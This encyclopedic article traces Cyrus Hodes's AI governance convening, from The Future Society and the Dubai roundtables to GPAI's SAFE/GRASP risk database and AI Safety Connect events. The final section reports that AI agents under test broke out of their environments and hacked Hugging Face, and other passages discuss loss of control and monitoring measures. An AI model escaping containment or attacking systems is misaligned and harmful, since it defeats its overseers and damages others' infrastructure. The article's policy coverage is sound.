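# Cyrus Hodes and the convening of international dialogue on AI safety

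## The Future Society and the Dubai roundtable

Cyrus Hodes is an organiser and investor who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-2010s he has helped build a policy group at Harvard, advised the government of the United Arab Emirates, and organised meetings where officials, company executives and researchers discuss the risks of AI. Much of this work concerns AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Hodes is notable mainly for the meetings. He and his partners help decide who attends, what the sessions cover and which government hosts them, though other people do most of the talking.

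Convening means bringing chosen people from different countries and sectors together to exchange information, build trust or prepare agreements. Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only serving officials, Track 2 talks involve nobody acting in an official capacity, and Track 1.5 talks mix officials with people from outside government. Mixed meetings bring lawmakers together with people who understand the technology, but cannot bind any of them. The author page *Cyrus Hodes* in the law and policy journal Just Security describes AI Safety Connect, the event series Hodes now runs with the French policy expert Nicolas Miailhe, as a Track 1.5 organisation. Globethics, an ethics organisation, classed its own 2025 dialogues on AI safety as Track II.

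"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. "Middle powers" are countries other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight. The UAE, which hosted the first large meeting Hodes helped to organise, is one.

Hodes came to AI from the study of security. According to his Stanford HAI profile, *Cyrus Hodes*, he studied at Sciences Po in Paris and later lectured there on international security. He also holds a master's degree in defence and geostrategy from Paris II University and one in public administration from Harvard. His biographies list him as a co-founder of the generative AI company Stability AI, which he has since exited, a former partner at the venture firm FoundersX Ventures, and a general partner at 1infinity Ventures, a fund for "responsible AI". These business interests are relevant to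 his advocacy because he has invested in the industry whose rules he wants to shape. The OECD's profile page, *Cyrus Hodes*, lists him under "civil society" while giving his job as co-founder of an AI company.

### The Future Society and its AI Initiative

The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Miailhe co-founded it in 2014 and first developed it at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe*. He was its chief executive until December 2023, according to TFS's profile, *Nicolas Miailhe*. Miailhe and Hodes have the same two master's degrees, from the same two universities.

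In 2018 TFS described itself as a "think-and-do tank" on the impact and governance of emerging technologies, especially AI. Its AI Initiative, the part of its work most relevant to Hodes, began in 2015 and brought together Harvard students, alumni and faculty with researchers and people from industry. The initiative's stated mission was to help shape a global policy framework for AI.

Sources disagree about whether Hodes co-founded The Future Society (TFS) or only the AI Initiative. *Cyrus Hodes*, a profile from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, where he is a non-resident fellow, says he co-founded TFS. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* and a Singapore government page, SCAI's *Cyrus Hodes* (2025), say the same, and the SCAI page adds that he was vice president. Stanford HAI and the OECD name him only as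 a co-founder of the AI Initiative. The Foresight Institute's *Cyrus Hodes* dates the Initiative's founding to 2015 and lists him as a senior adviser at TFS.

The Future Society's own pages do not fully settle whether Hodes co-founded the organisation (TFS). Its press release *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018) lists Hodes as director of the AI Initiative and Miailhe as president of TFS and co-founder of the initiative. TFS's profile of Miailhe has him co-founding the organisation in 2014 but names no partner. The safer claim is therefore that Hodes co-founded the AI Initiative, a year after TFS began. He may also have helped start TFS, but *Cyrus Hodes*, an undated biography from his time as an adviser to the UAE's AI minister, mentions only the initiative, and the dated pages that call him a co-founder of TFS are from 2025.

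### The Global Civic Debate

The AI Initiative's most ambitious project was an online consultation on how to govern AI. It ran for seven months in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and TFS published the results in September 2018. Hodes explained the method in an interview with The Innovator while the consultation was still running. The French company Bluenove supplied a "collective intelligence" platform, a website for collecting and combining many people's contributions. Participants posted proposals in discussion threads and voted. Community managers kept the discussions active, and "insight harvesters" and synthesisers condensed the contributions. The organisers presented interim summaries at the United Nations in Geneva, at the OECD in Paris and at Toutiao in China.

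The civic debate had seventeen named partners, including the engineers' association IEEE, the French data protection authority, the Tencent Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The final figures come from the executive summary of The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and can be compared with those Hodes gave during the second phase.

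| Measure | Second phase (Hodes in The Innovator) | Final report (The Future Society) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | over 400 | 2,200 |
| Votes and written proposals | almost 2,500 | 3,365 |
| Page views | over 28,000 | 70,390 |
| Hours spent reading or learning | almost 800 | 2,525 |

The number of participants rose more than fivefold after the interview, but contributions rose by only about a third. Either the late arrivals mostly read, or the final count includes people who came to the 21 online and offline events and rarely used the platform. Votes made up about three fifths of all contributions, and 702 people wrote something. That is a respectable number for a specialist consultation in 2018, but these were interested volunteers, recruited largely through partner organisations, so their responses cannot support claims such as the report's statement that trust in AI is "a universal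 desire".

The synthesisers reduced the material to seven insights. Several were broad: the public's idea of AI is out of date, expectations differ between societies, AI could bring large social gains, and it makes people reconsider their place in the world. One was a proposal to use blockchain, a shared tamper-resistant ledger, to secure personal data and perhaps to help govern AI, though the report described such uses as "largely early-stage". Another was a call for governance that adapts as the technology changes, so that companies and countries do not compete by lowering their ethical standards. A separate insight covered safety in the present sense, and the report concluded that fears about loss of control and major failures "merit careful consideration by the global AI community".

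The recommendations were more specific, and they fell under four headings:

- **Better knowledge for policymakers.** TFS wanted an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to assess the evidence regularly, and a centre to apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also urged a move from "United States versus China" to "United States with China" on technical standards and business models.
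- **Global governance.** Here the report favoured international technical standards and ethical codes first. Treaties were something to "explore", for data flows, autonomous drones and lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Data.** The main idea was a regulated global exchange through which organisations could share data.
- **Unemployment.** Governments should model the cost of new social safety nets and invest in lifelong training with employers and unions.

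The treaty topics do not include the control of highly capable general-purpose systems, which later became the centre of Hodes's work. The worry about loss of control appears in the insights but is largely absent from the recommendations.

Hodes told The Innovator that the team would take the report to government bodies in France, Britain, Germany, Japan, China, the United States and the UAE, as well as to the EU and the OECD. Diplomatic Courier's *The Future of AI Governance* summarised the report in October 2018 and picked out the idea of a global ethics committee that would act as a "watchdog" over companies. The clearest sign of the report's ideas spreading is the agenda of the Dubai meeting five months later, which included both the intergovernmental panel and AI for the development goals. However, TFS was helping to organise that meeting, which makes the agenda weaker evidence of the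 report's influence.

### The Global Governance of AI Roundtable

The UAE has hosted the annual World Government Summit since 2013. The 2018 summit in Dubai drew more than 4,000 participants from 140 countries, according to Zawya's *Artificial Intelligence can be a driver of job growth* (2018). On 10 February, the day before it opened, the UAE's Minister of State for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, hosted the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable. Almost 100 people from over 20 countries attended the day-long event. According to The Future Society, they included scientists, regulators, investors, and representatives of multilateral organisations, think tanks and companies.

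The host and its partner described the event a little differently. TradeArabia's *World Government Summit to host AI forum* (2018), which carried reporting from the UAE's news agency, presented it as a forum to forecast how AI would change the work of government. TFS presented it as a step towards policies that nations around the world would adopt. Committees dealt with AI in fields including transport, healthcare, energy, finance and law. Nicolas Economou, who chaired the law committee, ran H5, a company that sold AI systems to the legal profession and was a partner in the Global Civic Debate.

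The organisers summarised the first year's results in a briefing for the second, which a Mexican telecommunications regulator, Juárez Mojica (2019), attached to his official report on the trip. The 2018 participants had proposed four layers of AI governance, from the top down: central values such as equal rights and dignity; general ethical principles; laws and other public policy; and the standards, codes of practice and technical controls that put the rest into effect. They wanted some degree of human control over AI systems, varying with the type of system, and measures of AI's impact that count well-being as well as GDP. Their practical suggestions included government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems and regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try a new technology under supervision. Education, trust, privacy, bias and the competence of AI operators were listed for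 further study.

The briefing set three objectives for the series: to gather information on AI and AI policy around the world, to turn it into a governance framework and policy options that the UAE and other governments could use, and to become "the world's authoritative forum" on the subject. The organisers also promised "more implementable and practical solutions" for 2019. They planned fourteen expert groups, with each participant joining four, and drafted background papers for participants to discuss in two rounds of calls over the winter.

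The second roundtable, on 10 February 2019, grew to 250 participants, according to the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*. Daniel Faggella, who runs the market research firm Emerj, described dozens of tables spread over three or four sessions of about an hour each. He wrote that the guests included academics from Oxford and Stanford, OpenAI staff, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (Emerj, 2019). Juárez Mojica attended as his agency's representative and sat with academics and businesspeople. By the definitions above, that makes the roundtable a Track 1.5 meeting, although the organisers called it a "multistakeholder" expert forum.

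Safety was one of many subjects. One group discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and another discussed secure AI and cybersecurity. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the AGI session that Faggella joined. Faggella thought AGI was not yet a primary concern for policy people but was "still on the map". Marek Havrda (2019), policy director at the AI company GoodAI, reported in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* that participants saw a need for a "CERN for AI", a joint project like the European physics laboratory that would pool the best researchers under high security. They also wanted agreements on how to share the benefits of AGI.

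Other tables discussed quite different subjects. Havrda chaired a group on gradual economic change, which considered a tax on the attention that online services take from their users. Juárez Mojica sat at tables on standards, government capability, education and infrastructure for civilian drones. At the drone table he suggested that operators pay for licences, as phone companies pay for radio spectrum, and that the fees fund the new infrastructure. At another he raised smart cameras as a way to improve public security in Mexico. None of the fourteen topic titles mentions surveillance or military AI, although both could have come up under "The Geopolitics of AI".

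Hodes had a role on both sides of the partnership. In February 2018 The Future Society quoted him as director of the AI Initiative, which the UAE had invited to help with the organisation and the discussions. He praised the host's "visionary leadership" and called the event a possible model for the international governance of technology. He also advised Al Olama in the Prime Minister's Office, where, according to the undated biography *Cyrus Hodes*, he oversaw work on the international governance of AI and on AI for the development goals. His biographies give no dates for the post, but two of them describe his work on the roundtables as part of it. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government credits him with leading the roundtables as adviser, and Stanford HAI credits him with convening them for two years. This credit seems generous for the first year, since The Future Society's own press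 release named the minister as the leader. The post probably gave Hodes access and resources that a nonprofit could not match, but reduced his independence from the host.

The roundtable's effects are harder to establish. It is most likely to have influenced the OECD's work on AI principles, because the OECD's expert group on AI met in the same Dubai hotel on 8 and 9 February 2019. Miailhe belonged to that group, and Juárez Mojica attended both events. But the second roundtable probably came too late to influence the draft, since the OECD group had already approved the text in general terms by the time the roundtable opened on 10 February. The first roundtable was early enough, but a shared guest list is weak evidence that it had any influence. Holding the meetings in the same place on consecutive days did make it easier for experts to attend both, and Hodes and Miailhe later used the same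 approach when they held AI Safety Connect alongside larger summits.

Faggella thought that IEEE and TFS had done "an excellent job" in Dubai and was glad to see the various policy groups getting along. But he suspected that groups across the field would start to fight once regulators began to take up one group's recommendations over another's, which had not yet happened in 2019.

The Future Society had envisioned a yearly event supported by continuous research. Hodes's biographies credit him with two editions. The UAE held another round table of AI experts at the summit and published its proceedings as *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), but sharing a venue and format does not make it part of the same series. Hodes went on to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body with standing expert groups.

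## Projects in the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which pairs member governments with outside experts, launched in June 2020, after G7 declarations in 2019 and 2020, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025). Its experts sit in working groups, which have committees on particular topics. A committee proposes a project, GPAI's governing bodies help choose which proposals go ahead, and a few experts steer the work while partner organisations or contractors do much of the research and writing. The report gives the experts' personal opinions and binds no government. In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work in a single partnership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024). The partnership kept GPAI's name, but its secretariat is at the OECD and it follows OECD rules on procedure and budgets, according to *Future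 of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024). In the New Delhi declaration, GPAI (2024) committed to merging the two organisations' experts into one community and giving all members an equal part in decisions.

### Climate and biodiversity

In 2021 GPAI's working group on responsible AI had 35 experts from 20 countries. Its five committees covered subjects from drug discovery to social media. After consulting the governing bodies, the group chose two projects for the year, according to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021). One was a strategy for using AI against climate change and biodiversity loss. Nicolas Miailhe, Hodes's partner from The Future Society, led it with Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University.

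Hodes had a minor role in GPAI's climate committee, as far as the documents show. GPAI's annual report lists him as one of twenty "invited specialists" to the committee, along with people from the UN Environment Programme, the European Commission and the European weather forecasting centre. The committee's first report, *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021), also lists him in a smaller steering group with Miailhe, Chatila and two members of the working group, but he is not one of its seven authors. Stanford HAI calls him a GPAI "AI Expert". The 2021 documents do not give him that status, but the reports of his later GPAI project do.

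Climate Change AI's *Climate Change and AI* (2021), an announcement from one of the two groups that developed the report, says it contains 48 recommendations to governments. They fall under eight themes:

| Theme | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and digital infrastructure | 6 | Build portals for sharing data |
| Research and innovation funding | 8 | Choose projects for their climate impact, not their technology |
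| Deployment | 5 | Put AI experts in government climate teams |
| Reducing AI's harm to the climate | 4 | Do not directly fund uses that run counter to climate goals |
| Responsible implementation | 3 | Pay civil society members who sit on official task forces |
| Assessing AI's overall impact | 5 | Fund impartial outside assessments |
| Capacity building | 8 | Second AI experts to climate-relevant industries |
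| International collaboration | 9 | Pool data on problems that cross borders |

Solar power, one of the report's examples, shows how its recommendations fit together. Better software for forecasting the output of solar farms lets a grid operator keep fewer fossil-fuel plants in reserve. But because polluters do not pay the full cost of their greenhouse gas emissions, the operator saves less than the forecast is worth to society, and the companies that could write the software attract too little investment. Chatila and Miailhe call this a market failure in their foreword. The report recommends that a government first set up a task force for the energy sector, encourage open data standards and create a portal where developers can get the records they need. The government would then join regulated energy companies in an investment group that funds startups selling digital services, giving the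 companies that must install the software a stake in its success. Chatila and Miailhe concede in the foreword that the report "is not a delivery plan", and its summary table gives no budgets for these steps.

Clutton-Brock and colleagues describe three ways AI can also make climate change worse. People can use it for activities that directly raise emissions, it can increase demand for polluting activities or lock them in, and its own hardware and software have a carbon footprint. To address that footprint, they recommend that governments include cloud computing in carbon reporting and carbon pricing and, where appropriate, require companies to report emissions over an AI system's whole life cycle. They also recommend that governments buy AI and computing services only from companies with a net zero target that covers their own operations, the energy they buy, and their suppliers and customers.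 They say money for making AI more energy-efficient should come mainly from AI research budgets, not climate funds. None of the report's 48 recommendations would cap AI's energy use.

GPAI adopted the report at its November 2021 summit, according to *A responsible AI strategy for climate action*, and the project turned to biodiversity the next year. In *Biodiversity and Artificial Intelligence*, Clutton-Brock, Ament and colleagues (2022) proposed a network of "Biodiversity Policy AI Labs" where conservation officials and AI specialists would work together. They also wanted governments to require open data on supply chains that pose a high risk to biodiversity, and suggested an international task force on data about the causes of biodiversity loss. The environmental risks listed in the executive summary are that companies will use AI to entrench unsustainable businesses or to sell people more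 goods. The summary does not mention AI's own energy use.

Hodes does not appear in the biodiversity report's contributor lists, although the OECD profile places him on the committee. The same profile also places him on GPAI's agriculture committee, and a Federation of American Scientists biography places him in GPAI's pandemic response group. Neither source describes his work in these groups.

### The SAFE project

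Hodes had a much larger part in the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project, which dealt with systems that produce text, images and other content. In October 2023 the G7's leaders welcomed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and called for more practical projects with GPAI. GPAI added SAFE to its 2024 work plan that December. Hodes and another GPAI expert, Inma Martinez, had argued for the project since the end of 2023 and became its co-leads the following summer, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project*. The centre, which opened in July 2024 inside a Japanese government research institute, made SAFE its core mission.

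The project aimed to find practical ways for companies to make commercial generative AI safe without waiting for regulation. The team planned to identify existing safety work, then assess how effective it was and coordinate the people doing it, and finally present solutions to GPAI's members. The Tokyo centre put out a call to about 400 experts and chose 18. They worked in three tracks: the technical safety of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), the data that goes into those models, and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Martinez led the first two and Hodes led the third.

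The experts first met online in October 2024. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the SAFE Project Plenary Meeting* (2024) records that some worried policymakers' knowledge was not keeping up with AI safety. The experts held seven working group meetings before the project ended that December.

SAFE produced two reports. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga et al., 2025), the report for Martinez's tracks, reviews how developers and government AI safety institutes test language models. It finds that technologists, regulators and policymakers use words such as "safety" and "explainability" differently, which makes it harder for countries to align their policies, and recommends a common vocabulary. It also compares the EU's binding rules with the softer approaches of the United States, Britain and Japan. It lists Hodes as co-lead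 of the whole project but not as an author.

Hodes wrote the AGI report, *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (2025), with Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University. It describes a public database that links the risks of advanced AI to ways of reducing them. Hodes and Corruble led the mapping, the French AI safety centre CeSIA oversaw the literature review, and a team of five handled coordination and research. Apart Research and a Beijing institute for AI safety also contributed. The Future of Life Institute, the Tokyo centre and the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai funded the work.

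### GRASP and the database

The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai calls this work Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness (GRASP) and says that Hodes leads it. *AI safety solutions mapping*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the school expanded the original SAFE proposal into GRASP and then offered the resulting map to GPAI. The launch announcement, as carried in ITEdgeNews' *GRASP launch world's first AI safety solutions platform* (2025), instead calls GRASP part of SAFE. Both accounts describe the same database. Because Hodes led both the programme that supplied it and the GPAI track that received it, GPAI's use of the map is weak evidence that anyone outside the project endorsed it. Both SAFE reports also state that GPAI and OECD members did not approve the reports.

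The database consists of short articles, about 80 when Hodes and Corruble wrote their report. An article on a risk defines it, explains what drives it and links to possible solutions. An article on a solution describes how the measure works, which tools exist and where it falls short. A third type covers solutions still in development. Tags record the kind of harm, whether it concerns the time before or after a system's release, and the type of AI, such as a tool or an agent that acts for itself. A policymaker worried about loss of control could start from that category, move to narrower risks within it and follow links to measures such as monitoring a system for unusual behaviour or isolating it automatically.

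Published figures for the database's size are hard to compare. According to the launch announcement, it covered more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions, while the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project Outcomes* (2025) says it covers technologies and solutions from over 500 organisations. These figures may be consistent, since one article may describe several solutions. The top level of the classification also varies. The report has three broad categories (deliberate misuse, harmful side effects on society, and misalignment or loss of control), but the OECD essay lists eight, including misinformation and the race to build advanced AI.

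Hodes and Corruble have several kinds of user in mind. Policymakers could look for risks that need regulation, researchers for neglected problems, and companies for safety measures that suit their systems. The report also mentions entrepreneurs and investors seeking opportunities in AI safety, a group that includes Hodes.

The mapping's main selling point is that it shows which risks have no linked solution and so may deserve money or attention. This is a reasonable way to start a search but a poor basis for a funding decision, because in a collection of about 80 articles, a missing link could mean that nobody has a solution or only that nobody has written the entry yet. The paper describes the mapping as "not exhaustive" and says that it mainly catalogues solutions, citing evidence where there is some, but does not fully evaluate how well they work. SAFE thus largely completed its first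 step, identifying safety work, but made much less progress on assessing it.

The school launched the database in Paris on 9 February 2025, at the first AI Safety Connect, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GRASP/SAFE Mapping Launch Event* (2025). Hodes and Corruble write that the project began as preparation for that event. The event gave them a deadline and an audience. People who had not been invited could also use the database, which came with a list of contributors and what each had done. The discussions at the Dubai roundtable left no comparable record.

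SAFE's report did not appear on the OECD's site until September 2025, seven months after the launch, and it still had the placeholder "[insert website URL]" where the platform's address should have been. In its published accounts, the project does not name any government or company that has used the database to make a decision. At a GPAI workshop in Tokyo in May 2025, a group that proposed a separate map of AI governance frameworks wanted tabletop exercises to check whether people could use the frameworks. SAFE's report invites corrections by email but describes no similar test of its database.

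SAFE is over, and the Tokyo centre has moved on to AI agents. GRASP's status is less clear. The centre showed the toolkit to visitors in June 2025 (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, *Exhibiting at NICT Open House 2025*, 2025) and announced both reports that September (*Publication of the SAFE Project Report*, 2025). The centre's project page links to the database, but Hodes and Corruble said that updates would depend on funding and gave no schedule. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's undated page, *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness*, still describes the map as something "to be offered" to GPAI. Without a dated update, it is safer to treat GRASP as a published first version than as a programme known to be running.

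GRASP builds on a catalogue of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose team published its own database of solutions in July 2025. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) drew 831 measures from 13 documents. The team was still adding to its main catalogue that December (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

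## AI Safety Connect in Paris, New York and New Delhi

Hodes and Miailhe founded AI Safety Connect (AISC) in early 2025. Its first event, in Paris, included the launch of the GRASP database. AISC meets alongside the international AI summits and the UN General Assembly.

Britain opened the summit series in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and no host since has put "safety" in the title. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where companies still made commitments on frontier safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit, and Switzerland is due to host in 2027. In New Delhi, Hodes complained that safety "keeps missing from the title" and said that AISC aimed to put it back, according to *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026), an article from the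 Indian news agency ANI published in Lokmat Times.

Others share Hodes's concern about the summits' direction. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) credits Paris and New Delhi with bringing in more countries, but notes that each host still sets the agenda and that the series has only an ad hoc secretariat. It calls for separate technical meetings, so that bigger public events do not crowd out work on frontier AI. AISC already does something like this unofficially. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, has spoken at two of AISC's three editions, so the paper is not entirely independent of it.

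### Schedule, money and guest list

In a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Miailhe said AISC meets roughly every six months because the subject needs "a faster tempo". The speeches and panels attract ministers and some press coverage. AISC also runs smaller closed workshops alongside them, which Miailhe called trust-building exercises. Admission is by invitation, although people could register their interest in the main New Delhi day and join a waiting list.

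AI Safety Connect (AISC) named four supporters of the New Delhi event: the Minderoo Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the Future of Life Institute and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects. None is a frontier AI company, which gives AISC some distance from the businesses it wants to influence. But founders of three of the four appeared on the programme. Andrew Forrest of Minderoo gave the opening address and called for regulation. Eileen Donahoe of Sympatico, a former US envoy for digital freedom, spoke on the main day and moderated the ministerial panel. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, appeared on both days. Miailhe also has a business interest, since he runs PRISM Eval, which tests AI models.

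### Paris and New York

There is little public record of the Paris event apart from the database. Communications of the ACM reported that the speakers came from universities, nonprofits and technology companies. AI Safety Connect's *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (October 2025) put the combined attendance of the first two editions at more than 300. The organisers had planned for roughly 100 people in New York, so Paris probably drew about 200.

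The second edition took place at UN Headquarters on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week. Its organisers were the AI Governance Coordination Project, the research organisation FAR.AI, the Quebec AI institute Mila, and The Future Society. The UN missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil co-hosted it with the UN Development Programme, according to the organisers' press release, carried in Electronics Media's *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks*. The co-hosts gave the meeting diplomatic standing that a nonprofit could not have provided alone. Finland's foreign minister, Singapore's digital minister and senior officials from India and South Korea gave opening remarks.

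Bengio then described three dangers: concentration of power, misuse by bad actors, and AI that escapes human control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that some systems should never be built. A panel on company practice included Microsoft, the Chinese cloud provider UCloud and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, said it works with its members to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. On the last panel, Deval Pandya, an adviser to Canada's AI safety institute, said the institute chose to study synthetic content because similar bodies had neglected it. The institute made that choice before the meeting, but it is a modest example of the coordination AISC wants.

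The evening reception at the Yale Club was larger than the planned meeting. It drew 187 people, according to AI Safety Connect's *UNGA AI Week Closing Reception* (2025).

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The New York event also featured the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that had begun three days earlier. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable international limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Some suggested red lines concern uses of AI, such as letting it make nuclear launch decisions or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern the systems themselves, such as the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

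The campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, which made the call easier to sign. The call had over 200 prominent supporters when AISC presented it and now has more than 300, along with over 90 organisations. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai and two Beijing research institutes. Aguirre told the New York audience that the call represented "a very strong consensus". It does show agreement across rival companies and countries, but only among those who chose to sign, and they cannot commit their governments.

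The campaign and AISC also overlap. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French centre CeSIA led the campaign, which AISC and Miailhe both signed, and joined Aguirre on the red lines panel. When Iliadis asked whether red lines would stop innovation, Aguirre replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and pointed to nuclear diplomacy as proof that rivals can agree on limits. The comparison suggests that an agreement is possible, but it does not show how inspectors would verify one for software.

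### Workshops for frontier companies

AISC took up that problem in a closed workshop in New York on 13 October 2025, with places for at most ten people, mainly safety researchers at AI companies and independent evaluators. The first session covered what prevents companies from coordinating on safety, and the second covered how to define and verify risk thresholds. AISC asked participants to speak for themselves rather than their employers, and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Because no one had an official role, the format was closer to Track 2 than to Track 1.5, the label AISC uses for itself.

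The October meeting was a pilot for a larger series. AISC also held a half-day workshop in Singapore for 52 people, according to its undated *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, co-hosted it, and CeSIA and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance contributed expertise. The organisers wanted people from Chinese and Western AI companies to discuss how they might communicate in a crisis and to stress-test their safety thresholds. They also wanted to help prepare the second version of the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. The workshop had a clearer purpose than most AISC sessions because another body was already writing a document that could use its results.

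Miailhe said in New Delhi that AISC would soon publish results from the closed "scientific dialogues" it had held there with industry leaders. Outsiders can judge AISC's private work only by such publications.

### Three days in New Delhi

The third edition ran from 18 to 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit, and was AISC's largest programme so far. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI co-hosted the main day, which brought about 250 people to the Imperial Hotel for nine panels, speeches, workshops and demonstrations of safety tools. Most details of the speeches come from ANI, which relied on the organisers' releases. Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof told the middle powers that they were not "powerless spectators". Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European AI Office, said that 27 companies had signed up to the EU's voluntary codes of practice. Bengio warned that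 AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks within years, not decades.

One side event was a red lines workshop. According to AI Safety Connect (2026), its listed speakers included officials from Denmark, Brazil and Singapore, the head of Japan's AI safety institute, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the EU's AI Act. They were to look for where countries' existing limits on AI agree, and for ways to turn those limits into global rules. Iliadis and Segerie spoke again. The workshop had the same title as The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report from a London roundtable of more than 140 people that had also built on the red lines campaign.

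On 19 February AISC and the consultancy DGA Group held an evening event for industry. The first panel, with ServiceNow, Mastercard and Google DeepMind, discussed how companies decide whether a system is safe enough to release. The second, which included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discussed how differing national rules create uncertainty. Lokmat Times' *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* (2026) carried the organisers' summary, in which Hodes praised the participants' willingness to take safety seriously. He and Miailhe asked the companies to return to the next meeting with something concrete.

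Two attendees who were new to policy work published a less flattering account. They still preferred AISC to the main summit, which was free and open to everyone but crowded, vague and hard to navigate. At AISC they could question leading researchers in person, and they enjoyed a detailed technical conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also praised a session that quantified the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. At the industry evening they heard that some of the people calling for cooperation with China also support export controls against it, a tension the organisers' summary omits.

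Their main complaint was that the discussion rarely went beyond points everyone agreed on. Many participants could not name the evaluations or reports behind their claims about risk, and the programme suited policymakers better than engineers. They wrote that the red lines workshop repeated familiar points to people who already accepted them. Its proposed limits were so basic that hardly anyone would object, and nobody explained how to enforce them.

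The two attendees acknowledged that they could not follow every session and might have missed effects that an experienced diplomat would notice. Part of what they criticized was also deliberate, because the campaign presents red lines as the minimum on which rival states can agree, and a negotiation would start with such basic limits. The lack of an enforcement plan is harder to excuse, since enforcement is part of the call, which had only ten months left to run.

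### Incident reporting or a slowdown

The final event, on 20 February, was a one-hour panel in the official summit programme. It reached people who had not come for AI safety, and the disagreement was sharper than it had been at the hotel.

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, thought it was most important to build a system for transparency and incident reporting. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already published reports on how they manage AI risks, under a framework attached to the G7's code of conduct. He wanted companies to share failures and near misses next, using a common format from the Global Partnership on AI. In time this could grow into an international centre that passes alerts between governments and AI companies. Companies that reported in good faith would be protected from legal and commercial penalties, because otherwise they would have a strong reason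 to keep quiet.

Tallinn was more worried about what happens inside the companies before they release a product. He described a "cutthroat race" to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. He said the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both called for a slowdown the month before, but that neither could slow down alone. The US government was reluctant to interfere because it relied on AI for economic and competitive power. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 130,000 people had signed it.

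Donahoe asked Tallinn how a ban would work in practice. He answered that a ten-billion-dollar project is very hard to do even legally and impossible if illegal, so the cost of frontier AI makes it easier to govern. He also argued that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries. His point about cost is a good one, since projects of that size are difficult to hide. But a law stops a project only where a government is willing to enforce it, and Tallinn had just explained why the United States was not. He did not say who would check compliance.

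The two positions overlap. Cormann accepted that developers should occasionally pause to test their systems, and Tallinn wanted more people to know what the heads of AI companies know. The disagreement depends on whether there will be time to learn from mistakes. Incident reporting works if smaller failures come before the worst one and people act on them, but a reporting centre will not help if the first serious failure is an irreversible loss of control.

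A smaller failure did come first. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were still being tested, which supports Tallinn's view of where the danger lies. Governments have mostly responded with measures closer to Cormann's, including a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents.

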